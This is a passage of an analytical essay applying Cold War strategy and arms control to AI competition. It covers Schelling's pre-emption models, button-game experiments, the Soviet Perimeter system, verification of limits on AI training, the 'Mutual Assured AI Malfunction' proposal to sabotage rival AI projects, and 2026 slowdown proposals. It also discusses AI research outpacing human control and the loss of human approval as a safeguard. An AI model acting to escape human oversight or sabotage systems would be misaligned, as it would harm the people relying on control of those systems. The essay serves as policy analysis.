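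If each side's weapons are more vulnerable, so that striking first brings a loss of only 1 and suffering a first strike brings a loss of 20, the expected loss is 20p from waiting and 1 + 5p from striking. The threshold falls to one-fifteenth, so a 10 percent suspicion, which was harmless before, is enough to start a war.

Schelling tried to show mathematically that this fear would feed on itself, with each side's suspicion giving the other more reason to shoot. He found that this does not happen between calm people who know the odds. The chance of war either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty. Suppose both sides know that each has a 20 percent chance of attacking through madness or mistake. That is below the one-third threshold from the original example, so neither side has a reason to strike. Each can see that the other has no reason either, so the fear does not grow. If the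 chance on one side rises to 34 percent, its rival will certainly strike, and since both can see this coming, both strike.

Schelling found that fear compounds when people act out of nervousness. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot a burglar. The burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, which frightens the householder further. A faulty warning system has the same effect even if everyone is calm. Any warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget a government can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

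Suppose each side starts a crisis with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half of the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 4 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths instead, both settle at 20 percent. That is still below the one-third threshold but three times the threshold for the more vulnerable weapons.

In Schelling's model, both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. Under some conditions, the best bargain would be to have no warning systems. But neither side could easily enforce such a bargain, because neither can see how much evidence the other will demand before firing. An alarm threshold in software would be just as hard to inspect, and an operator could change it in seconds.

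### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

Schelling's calm players know the odds, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that fear can also compound between calculating players who do not know how much the other side would mind a conflict. In the model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon, and each knows only its own cost of building. There is a small chance that a country's cost is so low that it will build whatever the other does.

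For example, suppose that a country without the weapon loses 10 if its rival has it, that being the only country with the weapon is worth 0.1, and that the cost of building it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only countries with costs below 0.1, or 1 in 80, will build whatever they expect their rival to do. But a country with a cost of 0.2 will also build, because it has at least a 1 in 80 chance of losing 10 if it doesn't. Almost 3 percent of countries now build, so a country with a cost of 0.35 will too. After ten rounds of this reasoning, half of all possible countries build, and after fourteen they all do. Yet in nearly every case, both countries would have preferred that neither build.

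The process stops early if low-cost countries are rare enough, or if both sides know what one of them wants. Talk can also stop it, even though anyone can lie. Baliga and Sjöström find that if true aggressors are very rare, exchanging messages can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty almost to zero. But they point out that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system. It also fails if moving first is so valuable that a country would attack a rival it believed to be peaceful.

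In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), the same economists find that one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive only if conflict would do little harm and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise it makes the other side more likely to back down. Nuclear war would do extreme harm to everyone, which may help to explain why Cold War crises ended without one.

### Pre-emption in the laboratory

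Experimenters have turned Schelling's story into a game for money. Two people in separate rooms each get some cash and a button. Pressing the button costs the presser a little and the other player much more, and only the first press counts. If nobody presses before time runs out, both keep all their money.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the original version of the game, in which each player had 1,500 yen and could press a button that cost 100 yen and made the other player lose 1,000. When both players had a button, almost half pressed it. When only one did, 1 player in 26 pressed, so people attacked mainly because the other player could attack them. Their fear was justified. If both players are equally likely to press first, pressing loses less money on average than waiting once the chance of being attacked exceeds 18 percent,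 and the real chance was almost 50 percent.

Mifune and colleagues then ran the game with 176 Japanese students, giving each 1,000 yen and reducing the damage to 500. This raised the threshold to one-third. Nineteen percent of the students pressed, and at that rate pressing lost money on average.

Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, repeated the game with 140 students in China. When both players had buttons, 57 percent pressed, but 32 percent of those who faced no threat also pressed, so fear explains only part of the behavior. The researchers then added a blue button, which cost each player 10 of their 150 coins and disabled any further attack. Only 13 percent of the players who faced a threat now attacked, while 46 percent pressed the blue button and the rest waited. Many people who strike first apparently want only to be safe, and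 will choose a less harmful way if they have one.

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes an experiment in which pairs of Australian students earned money over 13 rounds. They could spend some of it on weapons called "rockets", which had no use except in a strike. A player with more rockets could ruin the other, and a strike between players with equal numbers ruined both. Nobody gained money by striking.

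| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 |

When both players could see the rockets, there were no strikes in the 12 pairs that stayed exactly level. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Even a tiny visible lead was dangerous, and the player who started ahead was usually the one who struck. Hiding the rockets made strikes rare, because a player who struck might be ruined too. This is some evidence against the fear that uncertainty about AI capabilities will encourage war, though real leaders may be more confident than students that they are ahead.

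In an earlier game by the same lead researcher, players had no weapons to buy, and fear led up to 80 percent of them to strike. That study, *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), found no pure nastiness among the players but a strong fear of it in their opponents. In *War or Peace?*, Americans played the button game against Chinese opponents, and positive news coverage of economic ties between the two countries made them strike less often.

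These players were risking small sums. A leader who launches a nuclear strike would kill millions and would have to expect retaliation. Almost everyone who attacked in the original game did so within the first second, while governments in a crisis usually have time to talk. The experiments make it plausible that people strike out of fear when they have no other protection, but they cannot show how often leaders would do so.

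### From haste to delegation

The argument for handing decisions to machines starts from the same shortage of time. If an attack will land in 10 minutes and destroy the means of responding, and a careful decision takes 20 minutes, a government that wants to respond has to decide how to respond before the attack begins. During the Cold War, governments did this in several ways, which differed in how much they left to people.

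Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the attack lands. People still decide, but they have only minutes and depend on the sensors. Damn Interesting's *The Apocalypses That Might Have Been* (2007) recounts that on November 9, 1979, American missile crews received a false alert that Soviet missiles were on their way. In 1983, the Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning to his superiors as a malfunction. He was right, but he later said that he had guessed.

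With two such alarms in four years, an automatic response would have been extremely dangerous. If two countries each had a system with a 1 percent chance per year of firing on a false alarm, the chance that at least one would fire within 30 years would be about 45 percent.

A government can also delegate launch authority to officers who are likely to survive an attack. Schelling warned that these officers might not be able to make the same decision a president would have made. The United States automated only the later steps of the launch process. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), a person had to start the process, and the system then carried the launch order to commanders in the field.

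The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, wrote that its designers wanted to prevent a sudden strike from paralyzing the Soviet arsenal. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what Blair (1993) identified as a test of the system. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked:

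1. In a crisis, officials switched the system on.
2. It looked for signs of a nuclear explosion, using seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors.
3. If it found them, it tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If nobody answered, it treated this as the time to retaliate.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically. ABC News reports that the system was not totally automatic, and Horowitz writes that in most accounts it passed launch authority to local commanders. Scholars also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that the system still existed but, as far as he knew, was not on hair-trigger alert.

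Perimeter is a weaker precedent for automation than its nickname suggests. It was designed to respond only after officials had switched it on and it had detected nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a signal on a screen. It may have reduced the pressure to act quickly, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. Thompson said that the United States had a similar arrangement, with aircraft in the air 24 hours a day, and that it told the Soviets about this to deter them.

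### Forces that can wait

Schelling compared vulnerable nuclear forces to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, so whoever shot first lived, and the survivor could say, "He was about to kill me in self-defense." If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling called the nuclear balance stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. The ability to retaliate after an attack is called a second-strike capability.

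If both sides in the earlier example have such forces, a side that strikes first now starts a full war and loses 6, while a side that is struck first loses only slightly more, 7.

| Forces | Only we strike | Only they strike | Both strike | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vulnerable | −1 | −20 | −6 | 7% |
| Fairly vulnerable | −2 | −10 | −6 | 33% |
| Able to survive | −6 | −7 | −6 | 86% |

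Schelling saw that forces that can survive an attack leave "less need to react quickly" to a possible false alarm. Jervis noted that a state that can absorb an attack can wait until its rival has acted before choosing its response. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights came on.

Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Concealment, dispersal, hardened shelters and aircraft kept aloft can therefore do more for a country's security than a larger arsenal. This was not obvious in the 1950s, when many people thought that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter listed Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among them in RAND's *The Delicate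 Balance of Terror*. Schelling cited the essay for anyone who assumed that American forces were safe.

He even found cases in which a country should help protect its rival. Two partners who distrust each other may keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a country might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system or by visibly giving up its ability to attack by surprise.

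Second-strike forces are expensive, take years to build, and work by threatening cities. The means of giving orders must also survive an attack, which was the problem Perimeter addressed. But second-strike forces remove the need to decide quickly, whereas pre-emption and automation are ways to act within the short time available.

### Where AI makes a handover necessary

The sixth premise mixes two kinds of speed. Schelling's gunfighter problem concerns how quickly a side can react to an attack, while advocates of an AI race mostly mean how quickly a side can develop and deploy new systems. The Department of War memorandum, for example, is mostly about how quickly new models reach the forces. A test that delays a new model by a month does not slow the reactions of the systems already in service. The gunfighter problem therefore does not support cutting tests, and an advocate who wants to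 cut them has to rely on the claim that falling behind would be intolerable.

Reaction speed does matter for human approval. Michael C. Horowitz gave an early account of the danger in the 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces a talk in which he asked how autonomous weapons would affect arms races and the stability of deterrence. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he expects leaders to automate more of their nuclear systems as they become less confident that their forces would survive an attack. He also warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

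In 2026, Horowitz still thought that this confidence would decide how riskily states used AI in their nuclear systems. He admits that the evidence is thin because governments have barely begun using it there. He points out that nobody has records of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning model on simulations. He also describes automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine and stop looking for its errors, which might lead a future officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm. He thinks the danger is greatest while people believe a technology works better than it does, and that it may shrink as users learn what the system can do.

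#### Nuclear forces

A country does not need automated launch if its forces and command system can survive an attack. AI can give its leaders more time if it detects and analyzes a possible attack sooner and leaves the decision to them. France, China, Britain and the United States have said that they will not let AI make key decisions about nuclear weapons, and the US Treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not on Horowitz's list of countries that have made such a commitment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and think that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

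#### Conventional weapons

A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. The handover to machines is necessary there, but it can be limited. People can decide in advance when and where the defenses are on, as Soviet officials did with Perimeter, and can restrict the machine to firing at incoming missiles.

Unlike a defender, an attacker chooses when to begin. If a person has to approve each target, some targets will escape, which may lead to more deaths over a long war. But the attacker can still fight, so removing the person would give it an advantage but is not necessary. Two armies might still push each other toward faster decisions, as Scharre feared. Air defenses, dispersed units and decoys would let a slower army survive long enough for its commanders to think.

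Some drones choose their own targets because jamming can cut them off from their operators. This is a real reason for autonomy, but it is unrelated to the speed of human judgment.

#### Cyber defense

An intruder's software can spread through a network while the person in charge is asleep. Defenders therefore need machines that can cut off an infected computer without human approval. This handover is comparatively safe because it affects only the defender's own systems and a person can reverse it later. A mistake may still do serious harm if the computer runs a hospital or a power station.

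A defender gains little by retaliating against a suspected attacker within seconds, may have identified the wrong culprit, and cannot easily undo the damage. Offline backups and separate networks serve the same purpose as hidden missiles, since an organization that can recover from an attack has time to investigate before retaliating. Slowing down can also work as a defense, as it did for the sites that limited access during the PHP emergency.

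The danger is greatest when cyberattacks threaten nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could help an adversary attack a country's command systems. A government that fears losing contact with its missiles might delegate launch authority even if the missiles themselves are safe.

#### Companies

A company that tests its model for an extra month loses sales, but it keeps its staff, its computers and its ability to release a better model later, so it can respond after its rival has moved, as Jervis described. Having people approve the actions of AI agents also takes time and adds to a firm's wage bill, and a competitor that skips the step may undercut it. For a firm that is short of cash, this may decide whether it survives. But its managers are still choosing between more and less profitable ways to work, and a rule that applied to every firm would remove most of the penalty for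 being careful.

A company would resemble a gunfighter only if the first firm to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead. Even then, the firm would need to be quick at research, and removing human approval from that research would take away a safeguard when a loss of control would do the most harm.

| Contest | Time to react | What a slow side loses | Is a handover necessary? | Substitute for speed |
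|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Minutes | Little, if its forces and command survive | No | Submarines, mobile launchers, protected command |
| Defense against incoming missiles | Seconds | The ship or base | Yes, for shooting them down | Dispersal, decoys, armor |
| Attacks on enemy targets | The attacker chooses | Some targets | No, but convenient | Forces that can survive a longer fight |
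| Containing an intrusion | Seconds to hours | Data and services | Yes, for isolating its own computers | Backups, separate networks |
| Releasing an AI product | Weeks or months | Sales | No, but convenient | Cash reserves, a common rule |

The answers for nuclear forces could change if AI made it possible to find submarines and mobile launchers, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. A country whose forces were exposed would be in the gunfighter's position. It would need years to rebuild a safe deterrent, but it could adopt launch on warning or an automatic launch system much sooner. An American effort to gain the ability to find these forces could therefore push China toward automating its launch decisions, and Americans' safety would then depend on the accuracy of Chinese software.

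## Could an agreement hold?

The fourth premise of the sample argument is that no authority can enforce restraint. None could during the Cold War either, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their most important weapons. Arms control theory took shape around 1960 to explain how enemies could do this.

### Cooperation between enemies

The founding idea of arms control appears in two books from 1961. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that could make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less costly to prepare for. The superpowers could share these aims while disagreeing about almost everything else, because neither wanted a nuclear war. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, argued along similar lines in *The Control of the Arms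 Race*. He doubted that disarmament would bring peace, because states would still have the quarrels that led them to arm.

The aim was therefore stability, which deep cuts could reduce. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one hides 20 more, little changes, but if each has 10, the same cheating gives one country three times as many as its rival.

States can also show restraint without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

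With no higher authority to enforce an agreement, each side has to enforce it by resuming its own build-up if the other cheats. The agreement can last if both sides prefer it to the race that would follow its collapse, and if each expects to discover cheating in time to respond. Inspections can give each side the confidence in the other that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

The two sides need not want the same thing from an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. He finds that governments usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated limits on missile defenses in 1972. But seeking advantage can also prevent a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on Schelling's point that each side has to weigh the shared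 gains from cooperation against its wish for the best terms.

In 1946 the Baruch Plan, the first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons, proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. It failed partly because, according to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same research finds that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. China would probably see an AI agreement that froze an American lead as a similar attempt to preserve American dominance.

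### Why agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse arms control because inspectors would learn things that could help an attacker. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. The transparency-security trade-off is that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

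In the model, a country keeps its promise if the chance that cheating comes to light, multiplied by the value of the deal, is at least as great as the expected gain from a secret program minus the program's cost. Cheating comes to light if the program succeeds, or if it fails and the other side notices it.

Suppose the deal is worth 20 to the country and a secret program costs 1. The rival's satellites and spies would detect 45 percent of secret programs in a year. Inspections could raise this to at most 80 percent without revealing too much.

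| Chance that the program succeeds in a year | Gain if it succeeds | Detection rate needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 39% | A deal without inspections |
| 10% | 150 | 67% | A deal with inspections |
| 10% | 200 | 94% | No deal |
| 20% | 100 | 94% | No deal |

People who expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden leap are describing something like the last two rows. But the model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's build-up at once and would be no worse off than without a deal. This is less reassuring if the state's own program has decayed during the pause and would be slow to restart.

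Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can end. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid the programs and protected him. Saddam had reason to resist, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese refusal to open data centers to Americans would likewise be weak evidence of a secret project.

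Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They don't claim that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

### What dual-use technology adds

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and some weapons are much harder to distinguish from that technology than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They sorted the episodes by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the technology is used.

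| | Few uses | Many military or civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with few or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with close inspections | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons. One agreement, with no inspections |

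"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a "dead zone" for arms control. It covers technologies that are widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy, and whose military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Checking compliance for these technologies requires inspections so close that they would reveal too much about a state's other capabilities. The one agreement in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke.

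The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused inspections. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had put its missiles in underground silos and launched its space rockets from well-known sites, so Americans could tell them apart without inspections. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite to either repair or wreck it, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

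Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning is plausible, but they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI is not among the 29 episodes they studied, so their conclusion is a forecast by analogy. Only five of the episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, whose civilian value would have made any strict limit very costly.

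### What happened to the treaties

| Agreement | Limit | How the sides checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage: 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Spies and press reports | Restrained battleship building until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze launchers for intercontinental missiles: 1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet | Satellites | Both sides kept to the launcher limits but added warheads |
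| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defense sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | Lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections | Removed 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
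| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty worked because warships take years to build and are hard to hide. Britain's Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft failed because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. France wanted inspections, but British officials feared that inspectors would find out how few weapons Britain had and that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection.

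The superpowers reduced the trade-off during the INF negotiations. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the fourth premise. The Soviet program that violated it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the program only in 1992. A promise that nobody can check is therefore a poor basis for restraint, particularly if a single secret laboratory could break it.

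A treaty can survive cheating. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty lasted another 13 years.

New START had proper inspections but did not survive the collapse in relations between Washington and Moscow. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine in 2022. The treaty allowed a single extension, which the two governments used in 2021. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals.

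NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States did, however, leave the INF Treaty over a violation. The paper also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who held that the enemies who most need arms control are the least able to agree on it. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, answers Gray by arguing that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Nixon, for example, signed SALT I during the Vietnam War.

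According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make arms control possible.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Regulators would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but nobody can yet define it well enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes checking that nobody is using chips for a large training run instead. Inspectors would exclude hardware too weak for this, such as personal computers, and check the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks. Verifiers have several places to look because chips are housed in servers, which are grouped into clusters inside data centers.

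| Target | Can a rival measure it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly, because few companies make them | Smuggling, and China's own production |
| Large data centers | Yes, from construction and power use | Who is using the chips inside |
| Large training runs | Only with access to the machines or trusted devices in them | Hidden or misreported work |
| Better training methods | No | The same chips produce a stronger model |
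| Copies of a finished model | No | Anyone with enough computers can run one |
| Military use of a general model | Rarely | The software may be identical |

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues, thinks computing power is the best thing to verify. The most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. He acknowledges that a country can use data centers abroad, and cites a report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives out of China to get around American chip limits. Even an exact count of chips would not show how they were being used. He hopes that special hardware could confirm that a system's properties have stayed the same without revealing how it works, but this needs much more research.

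If AI systems take over AI research, much of the work may consist of millions of small experiments, which a rule about large training runs could miss. These experiments would still need a great many chips, so a limit on total computing power would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict ordinary services.

Whether AI belongs in the dead zone depends on what an agreement limits. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check for one. This is doubtful in 2026, since the same companies build the strongest models and sell them to the public. But a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both military and civilian AI, so inspectors enforcing it would not have to tell them apart.

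Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided the problem with tanks in the same way, by banning all motor vehicles. That would have done enormous harm to civilians. Limiting only the largest training runs would do far less harm, though AI companies would lose some of their most profitable future products.

The other contributors to Kreps et al. disagree about what to do. Vaynman and Volpe favor an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce their proposal that military AI use separate hardware or carry distinctive marks, and would deny technology to outsiders who refused. They think companies would join out of self-interest. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But the cartel works only if a lead gained in secret would be short and of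 limited value. If superintelligence gives its first owner lasting supremacy, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, the temptation to cheat is too great.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI, when rivals can misjudge each other's progress. She thinks faster development could shorten this period if governments can see roughly what others are doing. Her argument depends mostly on that transparency, but a race gives both sides reasons to hide their progress. Brundage points out that competition has already shortened the time companies spend testing models before release. He thinks the United States and China could at least agree to keep AI under human oversight and protect the strongest models from theft.

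### Mutual sabotage as a substitute

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no signed agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. They argue that the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

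This answers the fourth premise on its own terms, because each side does its own enforcing. It also fits the founding idea of arms control, because both sides would share an interest in avoiding a fight over data centers.

But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage would have to stop a project before it succeeded. A state would need to know how close its rival was, which inspectors would struggle to find out. It would also have to decide how much progress was too much. A state that waited too long would fail to stop the project, and one that acted too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

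Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that a threat to retaliate in kind is weak against a state that is losing the race, because that state would accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leader's more advanced one. Hackers may also expect to remain anonymous, which makes threats against them less convincing. Mutual vulnerability is also hard to arrange. The American AI industry is large and mostly private, and many defenses against sabotage also prevent theft. If the US government left American laboratories open to Chinese sabotage, it would probably leave them open to Chinese copying too.

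Sabotage can delay a project by weeks or months, but the owner still has its staff and methods. The threat of sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreed limit, if both sides knew what would happen to anyone who broke it.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

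The statement doesn't call for a pause. It says that AI research may soon speed up beyond human control, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. So the signatories accept much of the fourth premise as a description of 2026, but treat it as a problem that research and diplomacy could solve.

Dario Amodei made more specific proposals. In June he called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After his September call for a slowdown, he outlined legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block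 risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The charge deserves consideration because Anthropic could afford inspectors more easily than a small competitor, and Vaynman and Volpe warn that AI rules could entrench the leading companies. But the waiting period would fall hardest on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Congress could address much of the objection by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier. It could also bar the leading companies from choosing their own evaluators.

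An American law would not bind China, but it would create trained evaluators, records of large training runs and experience with a waiting period, all of which a later agreement would need. It would also be a one-sided step of the kind Schelling and Halperin had in mind. If Chinese companies used the waiting period to overtake American ones, Congress could shorten it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

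Trump and Xi's governments discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. Their public accounts mix announcements, principles and remarks to reporters.

| Date | Commitment | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | An American announcement |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
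| November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Axios described the September result in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke compared Trump's and China's accounts of the November meeting in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's version.

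The military commitment would be the most demanding of the four, and a government can easily reinterpret an unwritten promise. Even a written version would be hard to check, because an outsider watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer approved it, and neither army would let the other read its software. The promise to keep AI under human control is even vaguer, since a government could believe it was keeping that promise while its companies skipped safety tests.

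According to these reports, neither government accepts a limit on chips, data centers or training runs. The September channel is the most practical step, because it reveals little that an attacker could use. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. A channel for AI incidents will be useful only if both governments report accidents that embarrass them.
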